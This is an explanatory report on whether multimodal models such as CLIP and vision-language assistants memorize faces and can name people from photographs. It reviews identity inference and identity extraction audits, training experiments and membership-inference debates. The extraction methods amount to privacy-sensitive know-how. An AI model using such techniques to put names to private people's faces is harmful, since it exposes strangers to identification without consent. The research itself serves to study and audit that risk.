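# Do large multimodal models act as face recognition databases?

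## What a face recognition database does, and how a multimodal model could do the same

Large multimodal models are neural networks that learn from images and text together. Developers train them on enormous numbers of pictures, mostly from the web, along with the captions and articles around them. Many of the pictures show people, and many of the captions name them. A model can therefore learn to link a face to a name strongly enough to produce the name from a photograph with no caption. This is called identity memorization, and the link is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

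A face recognition database, such as those run by border agencies and police forces, puts names to faces. How far a multimodal model does the same depends a good deal on who is in the photograph. A film star's name and face appear together on thousands of pages, whereas a private individual has little public coverage. It also depends on whether the question is about what a model can do or how it responds to users, since developers train many chat assistants to decline when a user asks who somebody is.

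This report covers two kinds of multimodal model. An image-text encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP, turns images and texts into lists of numbers and uses them to score how well an image matches a text, but does not generate text. A vision-language model, such as GPT, Gemini, Claude or Qwen-VL, takes images and text and answers in text.

### How a face recognition system finds a name

Takeo Kanade built the first fully automated face recognition system in 1973. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) divides a modern system's work into enrolment and recognition.

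To enrol a known person, the system takes a photograph of them, checks that the quality is good enough, and passes the face through a neural network. The network produces an embedding, which is a list of numbers (often 512 of them). Similar faces have embeddings that are close together. The system stores the embedding under the person's identifier, sometimes with the photograph so that a human can check a match later. The full set of stored records is called the gallery. To recognise a face in a new photograph, the system passes it through the same network and compares the resulting embedding with each stored one to get a similarity score. If a score clears a threshold chosen by the operator, the system reports a match, and the identifier can be used to look up the person's name.

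*Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) reports scores from ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network, on photographs of celebrities. Two photographs of the same person scored 0.49 on average, out of a maximum of 1, and photographs of two different people scored 0.08. The standard deviations were 0.17 and 0.12, so the two groups overlap. If the scores followed bell curves, a threshold of 0.30 would reject about 13% of same-person pairs and accept about 3% of different-person pairs. That might be tolerable for a single comparison, but every search against a gallery of a thousand strangers would produce about 30 false matches.

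Big galleries therefore need very strict thresholds. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) report tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran on commercial algorithms, with galleries of up to 12 million people. They calculate that limiting false alarms to one search in 400 in a gallery of 12 million allows only about one false match in 5 billion comparisons.

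Face recognition covers three tasks of very different difficulty. Verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person, as when an airport gate compares a traveller with a passport picture. Closed-set identification means picking the right person from a list known to contain that person. Grother and colleagues give the example of a cruise ship, where every passenger has enrolled and every face at the gangway should match exactly one record. Open-set identification means naming the person if they are on the list and answering "nobody" if they are not. A border watchlist works this way, and the right answer for nearly every traveller is "nobody". Real applications are almost always open-set, as Grother and colleagues point out, but many academic benchmarks run only closed-set searches. This difference affects how to interpret the research on multimodal models.

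The network that produces the embeddings is trained separately, on faces labelled by identity. One common method uses two photographs of one person and one of somebody else, and adjusts the weights until the embeddings of the matching pair are closer together than those of the mismatched pair by a set margin. The network learns to tell faces apart in general, including those of people who were never in its training data. The NIST tests depend on this ability. Developers had no access to the test photographs, yet with good portraits the best algorithms missed the right person in only about 0.1% of searches among 12 million people. A conventional system therefore uses its weights to tell faces apart and a separate gallery to record whose face is whose. A multimodal model that names a face from memory has both the ability and the identities in its weights.

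### How a list of typed names can stand in for a gallery

CLIP is the best studied image-text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover as many subjects as possible, they drew up 500,000 search terms and collected up to 20,000 image-caption pairs whose text contained each term. The terms included common words from the English Wikipedia and the titles of all Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. Many Wikipedia articles are biographies, so the terms very probably included the names of well-known people. This selection method is very different from enrolling people in a face recognition database, but it favours people with popular articles.

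CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, which produce embeddings of the same length. It trains on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. In each batch, it scores every image against every caption, for a total of just over a billion pairings, of which 32,768 are real. It then adjusts both networks to raise the scores of the real pairings and lower the scores of the false ones.

This procedure does not single out faces. If a photograph is captioned "Maria Lindqvist opens the new bridge" (an invented name), CLIP can pick that caption out of the batch by the bridge, without using the face. But if Lindqvist also appears in other photographs, at a desk or on a beach, the bridge doesn't help match those to their captions. Her face recurs across the photographs and her name across the captions, so linking the two lowers the training error. This is presumably how the memorization happens.

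Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, who use CLIP's scores to test whether a particular person was in the training data, write the score of an image $x$ and a text $z$ as

$$\mathrm{sim}(x,z)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(z)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(z)\rVert}\;e^{\tau}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the image embedding and $g(z)$ is the text embedding. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature term, $e^{\tau}$, scales up the cosines so that small differences have a larger effect. CLIP learns this factor during training. Radford and colleagues started it at about 14 and capped it at 100.

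To put a name to a face, a user types a list of candidates, perhaps in the form "a photo of Maria Lindqvist". The text network turns each line into an embedding, the image network does the same for the photograph, and the line with the highest score is the answer. Rubab and colleagues state explicitly that the list of names is the gallery here, but it supplies only the possible answers. Nobody has enrolled a face, so whatever connects a name to a face has to come from the weights.

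Radford and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities. Their best CLIP model chose the right name 59.2% of the time from a list of 100 and 43.3% from a list of 1,000. They noted that commercial celebrity recognition did better, but that CLIP had not been trained for the task. Because accuracy dropped with the longer list, a naming score means little without the list's length.

A second step turns the scores into percentages with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose three names have cosines of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.25, and the temperature factor is 100. The scores are then 30, 27 and 25, and the percentages are about 95, 5 and 1. A photograph of a stranger whose cosines with the same names are 0.20, 0.17 and 0.15 gives identical percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Taken at face value,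 these percentages give a wrong name a 95% probability. Used this way, CLIP performs closed-set identification, which means it matches every face to a name on the list, even if the person isn't on it.

### How a vision-language model writes a name

Most current vision-language models connect an image encoder, a projector and a language model in sequence, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making these models more efficient. The encoder turns the picture into a set of embeddings, one for each patch or group of patches. The projector, a small network, converts those embeddings into the format of the language model's input. The resulting vectors then sit in the language model's context like the embeddings of any other tokens (words or pieces of words), as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for Qwen2.5-VL.

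The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. With $V$ for the image tokens, $T$ for the user's text and $y_1,\dots,y_L$ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_L\mid V,T)=\prod_{j=1}^{L}p(y_j\mid V,T,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

A name is a short run of such tokens. If the image makes "Maria" a likely next token, and the image together with "Maria" makes "Lindqvist" likely, the model writes the full name. The candidates are in effect all the names the language model can spell. After writing a name, the model can add whatever its training text contained about that person, much as an identifier in a police system leads to a file.

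The technical report on Qwen3-VL, by the Qwen (2025) team at the Chinese company Alibaba, suggests that the link between face and name could be anywhere in the chain. The image encoder, SigLIP-2, is a relative of CLIP that has already been trained on captioned images. The team first trains only the projector, then trains the encoder, projector and language model together on about a trillion tokens. The designs have since become more alike. Qwen3.5, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes it, learns from mixed text, images and video from the start, though it still uses an image encoder.

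The report also describes data choices that could affect which links are likely to form. The Qwen team samples prominent entities more heavily than obscure ones, so that the model gets enough examples to learn from. It lists animals, plants, landmarks, food and everyday objects as example categories, but not people. The team also has another model rewrite web captions into fuller descriptions, using the original text as a guide. The rewritten caption may keep or omit a name that was in the original.

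A vision-language model answers in sentences, so it can refuse to identify a face, whereas an encoder returns a score for every name it is given. A refusal is weak evidence about what the model's weights contain, because the model can give the same refusal whether or not it has memorized the face.

### Four routes from a photograph to a name

When an assistant does give the right name, it need not have recognized the face.

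The model may have named the person from memory. In this case, which is the only one that counts as identity memorization, it uses the face alone, without other clues in the picture, and connects it to the name through an association learned in training and stored in its weights.

A model that names the person in a photo may have used cues other than the face. A footballer's shirt has a name on the back, a conference speaker wears a badge, and a news screenshot has a caption. Models are good at reading such text. CLIP learned to read text in images as a by-product of its training, and Qwen's training data includes 30 million images collected solely for text reading. Subtler cues also work. A ministry's crest on a lectern and a date on the wall may be enough for a language model trained on a lot of text about politics.

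It may have compared the photograph with another that the user supplied. Qwen3-VL accepts long inputs that mix text and images, so a user can paste in a labelled portrait and ask whether a second picture shows the same person. This task, called verification, requires some skill with faces but no prior knowledge of the person, and the user has in a sense supplied a small gallery.

The model may instead have found the name by searching the web. Many assistants can now use software and search tools. An assistant can read a company logo in the background of a photo, open the company's staff page and find the person's portrait there. The name then comes from a live page, so the assistant can no longer supply it this way if the page disappears.

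The remedy depends heavily on how the model gets the name of the person in a photograph, though the method may matter little to that person, since a stranger learns their name either way. Taking down a web page doesn't remove a link between a face and a name stored in the model's weights, and even if that link were removed, the model could still read the name from a badge in the photograph.

It matters for experiments too. A tester who wants to measure memory has to rule out the alternatives by cropping the picture to the face, covering any text, supplying no second photograph and switching off the tools. Even then, a model can use the face to guess. Kim and colleagues observe that a single image of a face shows a person's approximate age, sex and race as well as identity. If the picture shows a woman and only one of the ten names offered is a woman's, a model can pick the right name without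 having seen her before. The distractors (the wrong names) therefore have to be plausible for that face.

### Five properties of a database

We need to say what a face recognition database does before we can usefully say whether a model is one. Five properties seem to matter most, and the evidence may well show that a model has some of them but not others.

The first property to compare is coverage, meaning who is in the database. The operator of a conventional gallery can print a list of the people in it. They need not be famous. People were in NIST's mugshot gallery because they had been arrested, and one photograph was enough to enrol each of them. Galleries can also be built from the open web, as with Clearview AI, which Hintersdorf and colleagues note was fined for scraping facial images. According to Kim and colleagues, the largest known face database reportedly holds 50 billion faces.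 No one draws up a list of the people a multimodal model covers, so researchers have to test whom it can name. Rubab and colleagues found that CLIP names people more accurately when a standard test collection holds more photographs of them, a count they treat as a rough measure of web exposure. Coverage matters because a model that names only celebrities gives users little they couldn't find in a magazine, while one that names private individuals threatens people who never sought attention.

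Another measure of a lookup is its precision, the share of the names given that are correct. A wrong name can harm somebody who was not in the picture. Precision varies with the photographs. The error rate of about 0.1% in the NIST tests was for good portraits. With pictures from immigration kiosks, where people were looking down at a screen, even the better algorithms often had error rates above 20%.

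Precision depends heavily on whether the system declines to name people it doesn't know. Suppose someone runs 1,000 photographs from a street through a system that knows 10 of the people in them. It names all 10 correctly and gives a name to just 1% of the other 990. About half the names it returns are then wrong, even though it makes very few mistakes per photograph. This is why the false positive rate matters, which is the share of unknown people whom the system wrongly reports as known. Grother and colleagues note that a system set to return a fixed number of candidates has a false positive rate of 100%, because it returns candidates for everybody. CLIP does the same when it is given a typed list and no threshold.

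With a threshold, the system misses some people who are in the gallery because they score below it. When NIST allowed only one stranger in a thousand to produce a false match, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of the people who were enrolled. Rubab and colleagues ran a similar experiment with CLIP. It picked the right celebrity from 500 names for 88.7% of photographs. When they set a threshold that let through 1% of people not on the list, it correctly named 55.5% of those who were, though this figure varied widely between runs. A vision-language model has no external threshold of this kind. It has to write that it does not know, so testers have to measure whether it does so at the right times.

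The operator of a working database can also add a person to it. *Face Recognition Vendor Test FRVT 2018* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2017), the plan for an earlier round of the NIST tests, required every algorithm to provide a function that inserts one new person into a finished gallery, and NIST timed that function. Without one, a system can only identify people who were in it when it was built. A user of an image-text encoder can quickly add a name to the typed list, but the name only helps if the weights already connect it to a face. Pasting a labelled portrait into a conversation with a chat model adds the person immediately, but only for that conversation. Adding a person permanently to the memory of either kind of model requires further training.

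The last property is deletion. The same test plan required a function that removes one person from a gallery, given only an identifier, after which searches continue. ISO/IEC's *Biometrics*, an international standard for biometric services, lists deleting a subject's data among the basic operations, along with adding and identifying a subject. The "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law depends on deletion, and someone who objects to being in a database will care about this property most. Deleting a person from a gallery is easy because each person has a separate record, and removing one leaves the others unchanged. A link in a model's weights has no separate record, so removing it means altering numbers that the model also uses for other faces and for everything else it does.

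## Training experiments: how many photographs it takes to learn a face

When a released model fails to name somebody, an outsider usually cannot tell whether that person was missing from the training data or was included but the model did not learn their face. Researchers who train their own models can tell, because they choose the people, decide how many photographs of each to include, and then check which faces the model connects with names.

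Hintersdorf and colleagues released the founding work in 2022 and the journal version in 2024. Since then, other researchers have made their test harder, run related experiments on models that write text, and questioned whether a positive result can prove anything about training data.

### The identity inference test

To find out whether a particular person was in a model's training data, the tester must already have that person's name and some photographs (up to 30 in these experiments), but needs only the model's outputs, not its weights. It works like this:

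1. The tester draws up a list of 1,000 names that includes the right one. Hintersdorf and colleagues made the wrong ones by combining popular American first names with common American surnames.
2. The tester puts every name into 21 caption templates, such as "a photo of X", "actor X" and "X at a gala".
3. For each photograph and each template, CLIP scores the 1,000 captions, and the name in the highest-scoring caption counts as its choice.
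4. The photographs then vote. The name that CLIP chose most often with a given template becomes that template's answer.
5. The tester counts the templates whose answer is the right name, and reports the person as a member of the training data if the count reaches a threshold.

With $z_n^*$ for the answer of template $n$ and $z_{\text{real}}$ for the right name, the count is

$$S=\sum_{n=1}^{21}\mathbb{1}\left[z_n^*=z_{\text{real}}\right]$$

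Hintersdorf and colleagues set the threshold at 1, so one template out of 21 was enough.

This is a much easier task than looking somebody up, because the tester supplies the name that the user of a face recognition database is trying to find out. The vote also hides many mistakes. It comes out right even if CLIP picks the right name for only 12 of 30 photographs, as long as its other 18 answers are spread over different names.

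Hintersdorf and colleagues put the chance of the test succeeding by luck at 1 in 1,000 for one photograph, multiplied by another 1 in 1,000 for each further photograph that has to agree. But 30 photographs of one stranger look alike, and CLIP may well give most of them the same wrong name. The vote would then do little to reduce the chance, which would be closer to 1 in 1,000 for each template. Since the test needs only one of the 21 templates to succeed, the total could be as high as 2.1%, assuming every name on the list is equally likely. That is still low, and it fits the false positive rates of up to 1.8% that they measured in their own training runs.

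### From one photograph to 75

For these experiments, the researchers used Conceptual Captions 3M, a set of 2.8 million image-caption pairs whose makers had replaced people's names with general terms such as "actor". They used face recognition to find the 200 of 530 actors who appeared least in the pictures, then added captioned photographs of 100 of them to the training data and kept the other 100 out. They trained 18 CLIP models from scratch, one for each combination of three image network designs and six numbers of photographs per added actor (75, 50, 25, 10, 5 or 1).

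With one photograph per person, the test identified 24.9% of the people as members. With ten photographs it identified about two in three, and with 75 it identified more than 95%. The figures for one and ten photographs are for an image network called ViT-B/32, and the other two designs gave very similar results. The rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of photographs, by about 10 to 13 percentage points per doubling.

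All 200 people were actors, because Hintersdorf and colleagues did not want to experiment on private individuals. I think an actor with ten captioned photographs in the dataset is still a reasonable stand-in for a private individual with ten, because fame can affect a model trained from scratch only through the pictures and captions in its data.

The single photograph in the "one photograph" result appeared 50 times, though, because training ran for 50 passes over the data. Ten photographs appeared 500 times in total.

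The lack of names in the original captions is a bigger worry, because the 999 wrong names on the list had probably never appeared in training, while the right name had. A model could then pick the right name because it was the only one linked to pictures of actors in general, without connecting it to this actor's face. Templates such as "X at a gala" would make that easier. Including the names of the other 99 added actors on each list would have ruled this out.

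### Rare celebrities among 400 million pictures

The second set of experiments is less open to that doubt, because the captions still contained ordinary names. Hintersdorf and colleagues tested three CLIP models that the OpenCLIP project had trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. They could not choose who was in this data, so they searched the captions for names. All 507 actors with enough test photographs appeared, so they searched for 18 European celebrities to find people who were absent. Ten of those appeared too, leaving eight non-members to compare with 144 people named in fewer than 300 captions each.

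All three models recognized more than 69% of the 144 people. The largest, ViT-L/14, recognized about three in five of those with 25 to 50 captions. None of the eight non-members produced a false positive, but with so few people, a test with a 31% false positive rate would still produce none about one time in 20.

The test also succeeded for some people with very few pictures. It correctly reported Guido Cantz, a German television presenter, as a member, although his name appears in only two of the 400 million captions. The eight non-members were also European, and CLIP did not consistently choose their names, which is evidence against the idea that Cantz's German name stood out among American ones. But Cantz is a hand-picked example, and caption counts are rough. A search for a full name misses captions that misspell or shorten it, and a caption with the name can accompany a picture without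 the face.

### Does the number of photographs matter, or their share?

Ten photographs in 2.8 million pairs is about 3.6 per million, compared with about 0.06 to 0.13 per million for 25 to 50 photographs in 400 million pairs.

| Training data | Photographs per person | Photographs per million pairs | Members recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million pairs | 1 | 0.36 | 24.9% |
| 2.8 million pairs | 10 | 3.6 | about two in three |
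| 2.8 million pairs | 75 | 27 | more than 95% |
| 400 million pairs | 25 to 50 | 0.06 to 0.13 | about three in five |

The absolute number of photographs of a person appears to matter more than their share of the training data. Rare celebrities had a smaller share of the 400 million pairs than actors with a single photograph had of the small dataset, yet the model trained on the 400 million pairs recognized more than twice as many of them. This suggests that adding other people's pictures to a dataset does little to protect anyone.

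An experiment on text suggests the opposite. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens and inserted the same passages, including invented biographies, up to 256 times. Memorization depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the corpus, so models trained on the smaller corpus were better at memorizing a password that appeared once. Models could also forget passages that appeared only early in training.

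Wei and colleagues changed only the size of the training corpus, but the two sets of CLIP models differ in much more than corpus size. ViT-L/14 is far more accurate, scoring 73% on a standard object recognition test against 14% for the small ViT-B/32 models, and a better vision model may need fewer examples to learn a face. The number of passes over the data probably differed too.

The batches also differed in size, which might reconcile the findings. The small runs used 1,024 pairs per training step, so one pass took about 2,700 steps, and a person with ten photographs appeared about once every 270 steps. If the LAION models used batches as large as OpenAI's 32,768 pairs, one pass took about 12,200 steps, and a person with 25 to 50 photographs appeared once every 240 to 490 steps. By that measure, the two groups had about the same exposure. This is only arithmetic, and it ignores that each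 pair has less influence on a step when the batch is larger. A firm answer would need an experiment that applies the *Hubble* design to faces, adding the same photographs to a small and a large dataset and changing nothing else.

### Why training stores rare people at all

A person who appears in ten of 2.8 million training photographs contributes almost nothing to a model's average error, so it is not obvious why the model would learn to store anything about her. The best-known explanation is Vitaly Feldman's long-tail argument, which Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) summarize in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*. Real data contain a few common categories and many rare ones. Each rare category adds little to the error, but together they account for a large part of it. General rules are little help with a category that has only one or two examples, so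 a model has to memorize those examples to do well on new ones from the same category.

A model can learn what a bridge or a woman in her fifties looks like from other people's pictures, but no rule connects the shape of a face to the surname Lindqvist. The name is close to a random label, and Li and colleagues cite experiments in which neural networks learned randomly assigned labels perfectly.

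Feldman defines memorization by leaving an example out. For a training algorithm $A$, a dataset $D$, and an example $x$ with label $y$, the score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,D,(x,y))=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x)=y]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus(x,y))}[f(x)=y]$$

If models label a photograph correctly 70% of the time when it was in their training data and 5% of the time when it was not, the score is the difference, 0.65. The natural way to measure memorization of an identity is to leave out all of that person's photographs. Comparing the 100 actors included with the 100 left out approximates this.

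Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, adapted the definition to CLIP. They compared how well an image and its caption match in a model trained with that pair and in one trained without it. The images showed everyday scenes rather than named people. When they shuffled the captions of 500 out of 5,000 pictures, the pairs with wrong captions had an average memorization score of 0.586, against 0.440 for the rest. Unusual pictures with correct captions also scored high. A name is like a wrong caption in that nothing else in the data predicts it from the picture. This suggests that CLIP would memorize names strongly, though Wang and colleagues did not test that.

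They also found that not all memorization is useful. Removing up to about 100 of the most memorized pairs and retraining made CLIP better at classifying images, but removing several hundred made it worse than removing the same number at random. Their explanation is that wrong captions do harm, while unusual but correct examples help with rare cases. A correctly captioned portrait of an obscure person would be one of the helpful examples, so a developer who cares only about accuracy has little reason to remove it.

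### Varied photographs and hidden traces in vision-language models

The CLIP runs with one photograph per person combined few pictures with many repetitions. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, tested the effects of variety and repetition separately. They invented 100 people and used an image generator to make 100 training pictures of each. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open vision-language model from Google, to answer with the person's name, and tested it on new pictures. When they repeated a single picture, accuracy began to fall after about 25 passes, because the model was learning that particular picture rather than the person's face. When they used a different picture in each pass, accuracy rose and stayed high. Someone with 50 different photographs online is therefore probably easier for a model to learn than someone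 with one portrait that appears on 50 pages.

It is unclear how much of this was face recognition. Each invented person had a fixed hairstyle, clothing and accessories, and the test picture presumably showed them too. Models trained only on pictures could also name people from written descriptions, though less accurately, so they must have linked names at least partly to features that words can describe.

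The whole task in that experiment was naming people. In *Watch Out Your Album!*, Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied personal details that are irrelevant to the task. They stamped invented usernames and ID numbers on pictures and fine-tuned two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, to answer ordinary questions about the scenes. The stamps were random, so they did not help predict the answers over the whole dataset. Within a small batch, however, a username can coincide with a certain kind of answer by chance, and the training step then adjusts the weights as if the username predicted the answer. Consistent with this, the stamps changed the direction of the weight updates more when batches were smaller.

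To look for traces, Ju and colleagues showed the models new pictures stamped with a username but no ID. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to distinguish usernames in the fine-tuning data from new ones. When they asked Qwen-VL about the ID, the classifier was right 82% of the time before fine-tuning and 90% to 91% afterwards. But the model never gave the right ID when they asked for it directly.

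The evidence seems too weak to support Ju and colleagues' conclusion that the model had linked usernames to IDs internally. The classifier only had to separate familiar usernames from unfamiliar ones, which it could do even if the model had stored nothing about the IDs. Its starting accuracy was already 82% because the usernames were legible in the pictures and there were only five in each group. Five usernames were spread over half of the fine-tuning images, so each appeared on about a tenth of all the fine-tuning images, far more often than any private individual would in web data. The experiment does show that a model can retain signs of having been trained on personal details that it does not reproduce on request.

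*Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on named portraits of fictional people could draw the right face from a name, but their written descriptions of the same person's eyes or hair were only guesses. The way a model is tested can therefore make a large difference to what it appears to have memorized.

### Where model size helped

Larger models memorized more in only some of these experiments. In the runs on 2.8 million pairs, Hintersdorf and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between their image networks, although the largest had more than twice as many parameters as the smallest of the same family. Perhaps even a small model has enough capacity to memorize 100 extra people.

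Among the LAION models, ViT-L/14 had a true positive rate (the share of members correctly reported as members) 11.75% higher than ViT-B/32 and 3.6% higher than ViT-B/16. The authors attribute this to model size. But the two smaller models have nearly the same number of parameters and differ mainly in the width of the patches they divide an image into, which is 32 pixels for ViT-B/32 and 16 for ViT-B/16. Most of the improvement came between these two models, so smaller patches may explain more of it than extra capacity. Webster and Furon later ran a harder version of the test and found no clear trend with size.

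Average memorization rose slightly, from 0.438 to 0.457, when Wang and colleagues moved to a larger CLIP model. Wen and colleagues found the clearest effect of model size, with accuracy rising steadily from 4 billion to 12 billion to 27 billion parameters. Those models were fine-tuned specifically to name people, so the result may not apply to names learned incidentally from web captions.

### Can a correct name prove that someone was in the training data?

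Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that people could use identity inference in court as evidence that a company trained a model on their photographs without consent. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that tests of this general kind cannot support such a claim. Convincing evidence needs a known false positive rate, which is the chance that the test would flag a model that was not trained on the data. Measuring this rate properly would require training the same model again without that data. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial model because they don't know its training set or exact training procedure, and the cost would be prohibitive.

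The usual substitute is to run the test on people or documents known to be absent from the training data, but these tend to differ from the ones in dispute. Articles published after a model's training cutoff, for example, mention newer events. Similarly, the eight non-members for LAION-400M were Europeans who were less well known internationally, so a low false positive rate for them is weak evidence of a low rate for a Hollywood actor.

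Zhang and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical model whose developer removed the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model would still assign the name "Harry Potter" a higher probability than an equally ordinary invented name, because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles use it. Someone testing the model could mistake this for evidence that it had trained on the books. Rezaei and Liu (2022) had made a similar complaint about images in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, writing that membership tests often flag pictures that merely resemble the training examples.

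Both points are serious problems for someone trying to prove that a company used one particular photograph. They are less serious for a claim that a model learned a particular person's face, because the model could have learned Lindqvist's face from a newspaper rather than from her own website.

There is also a reply to the main objection, and Zhang and colleagues supply the basis for it. They accept evidence from extraction, where a model produces something it could hardly have hit on by chance. If $|P|$ is the number of prompts tried and $|U|$ the number of plausible outputs, all about equally likely, then

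$$\text{false positive rate}\lesssim\frac{|P|}{|U|}$$

Their examples are long passages of text, but a full name may qualify too. If a face is compatible with 100,000 equally likely names and a tester tries 20 prompts, the chance of getting the right name by luck is at most about 1 in 5,000. This calculation doesn't require a group of true non-members. Its weak point is the assumption that the names are equally likely. A face indicates approximate age, sex and ethnicity, and some names are very common, so a correct "Maria Garcia" is much weaker evidence than a correct "Guido Cantz".

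The argument is also much stronger when the model has to produce the name unaided. When it chooses from a typed list, it can pick a celebrity's name because that is the only famous one there. In *DIS-CO*, a study of films, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o unremarkable frames, such as landscapes and minor characters, from films released after its training data ended. With four titles to choose from, it picked the right one 41% of the time. When it had to write the title itself, it was right for 0.2% of the frames, compared with 34% for older films.

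## Audits of released image-text encoders: how many faces they can name

Identity inference only works if the tester already has the right name. *Multi-modal Identity Extraction* (Webster and Furon, 2025) attempts the harder task of recovering the name from photographs alone, which it calls identity extraction. The paper tests publicly available OpenCLIP encoders, using only the scores they give to image-text pairs.

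### Eight thousand faces and a million names

The faces came from VGGFace2, a collection of photographs of celebrities, politicians, athletes and other public figures. *VGGFace2* (2017), the paper that introduced it, reports an average of 363 photographs per person, taken from Google Image Search. Webster and Furon used photographs of about 8,000 of these people, roughly a quarter of them non-white. The collection used in the original identity inference study has only 46 non-white people. Since VGGFace2 is a collection of public figures, the results are weak evidence about private individuals.

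The distractors were the titles of all English Wikipedia pages about living people, roughly a million names, except those that also belonged to someone in VGGFace2. Many of these names appear in web captions, unlike the invented names in the original study, so the right name is less likely to stand out.

The researchers also needed to know who was in the training data. Most of the encoders were trained on LAION-2B, a public set of about two billion image-text pairs, so the researchers searched its captions and counted a person as a member if the name appeared more than ten times. This gave about 7,000 members and 1,000 non-members, compared with eight non-members in the original web-scale test.

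### Identity inference with a thousand non-members

Webster and Furon first repeated the original test on four encoders trained on LAION-2B, using 20 caption templates and 999 wrong names. They set the threshold so that 0.25% of non-members produced a false positive. The test detected between 13.5% and 21.4% of members, depending on the encoder.

The test worked better with a single template, "A photo of" followed by the name, and many more wrong names. The researchers think the original version produces more false positives because VGGFace2 is so diverse that sometimes only one name on the list suits a person's apparent ethnicity. A longer list contains more names that suit the face equally well, so a lucky guess is less likely. With the full million names and only ten photographs per person, the test detected between 25.1% and 36.4% of members.

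The exact percentages are imprecise because 0.25% of 1,000 non-members is only two or three people, and the threshold depends on their faces. When the testers allowed a false positive rate of 1%, or about ten people, the detection rates with the million names rose to between 52.8% and 60.8%. Some of the false positives may be correct detections, since a "non-member" here can have up to ten captions in the training data, and the original study reported success with Guido Cantz, who had two.

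### Accepting a name only if it clearly beats the runner-up

In extraction, the tester doesn't know which name to check, so the method has to pick one from the whole list or answer "nobody". As in identity inference, each photograph votes for its highest-scoring name. The simplest rule accepts the name with the most votes if its share of the votes is above a threshold. Webster and Furon noticed that this rule often fails when several similar names compete, typically names with the same first or last name. Their own rule compares the winner with the runner-up. With $f_n$ for the share of votes that name $n$ receives, and $n^*$ for the name with the most votes, the answer is

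$$\hat n=\begin{cases}n^* & \text{if } \dfrac{f_{n^*}}{\max_{n\neq n^*} f_n}>\tau\\[2ex] \text{nobody} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a tester has 300 photographs of a woman named Maria Lindqvist (the names and numbers are invented). "Maria Lindqvist" gets 66 votes, "Maria Lundqvist" gets 6, and the other 228 are spread over more than a hundred names. The encoder is wrong about most of the photographs, but the winner has 11 times as many votes as the runner-up, so the rule accepts the name if $\tau$ is 3.

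Now suppose the encoder was not trained on photos of another woman, Karin Holm, but associates her face with Scandinavia. "Anna Bergström" gets 81 of her 300 votes, "Anna Bergman" gets 74, and "Eva Bergström" gets 60. The top name has only 1.1 times as many votes as the second, so the answer is "nobody". The simple rule with a 25% threshold would have got both women wrong. It would have identified Holm as Anna Bergström, with 27% of the votes, and failed to name Maria Lindqvist, whose own name got only 22%.

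The rule needs many photographs to work well. With only ten, the winner might have three votes and the runner-up one, and switching a single vote from the winner to the runner-up would turn a ratio of 3 into a ratio of 1.

### From a third of the people to fewer than one in a hundred

The table shows the share of people whom the runner-up rule named with at least a given precision. The first two results columns use all photographs of each person, and the last uses ten. DataComp is a dataset whose makers blurred faces before training.

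| Encoder | Training data | 99.5% precision | 95% precision | 95% precision, ten photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14 | LAION-2B | 32.5% | 47.4% | 41.7% |
| ViT-B-32 | LAION-2B | 23.2% | 41.9% | 34.2% |
| EVA-E-14 | LAION-2B | 21.8% | 44.3% | 41.1% |
| ConvNeXt-XXLarge | LAION-2B | 15.9% | 41.8% | 34.1% |
| ViT-H-14 | LAION-2B | 0.7% | 38.6% | 30.0% |
| ViT-H-14 | DataComp | 16.5% | 29.8% | 25.3% |
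| ViT-L-14 | DataComp | 1.9% | 24.9% | 13.2% |

ViT-G-14 named the most people, about a third of them (roughly 2,600 of 8,000), with no more than one mistake in 200 names. That is a lot for a model that wasn't designed to recognize faces and had to pick each name from about a million. But ViT-H-14, another large encoder trained on the same data, named only 0.65% of the people.

ViT-H-14 named 38.6% of the people at 95% precision, not far behind the other encoders, so its low score at 99.5% precision doesn't mean it can name very few people. At 99.5%, one wrong name among the 199 most confident answers is already too many, so a few confident mistakes can lower the score sharply. Scores also depend heavily on the scoring rule. EVA-E-14 went from 0.7% with the simple rule to 21.8% with the runner-up rule, although its weights and votes were the same. The runner-up rule doesn't always raise the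 score. At 95% precision, ViT-G-14 named 52.0% of the people with the simple rule and 47.4% with the runner-up rule.

Some of the confident mistakes may be near misses. When Webster and Furon required only the right last name, ConvNeXt-XXLarge succeeded for about twice as many people at 99% precision. A few of the mistakes could be other versions of the right person's name, such as a Wikipedia title with a middle initial, because removing exact matches from the list of distractors would not remove such variants.

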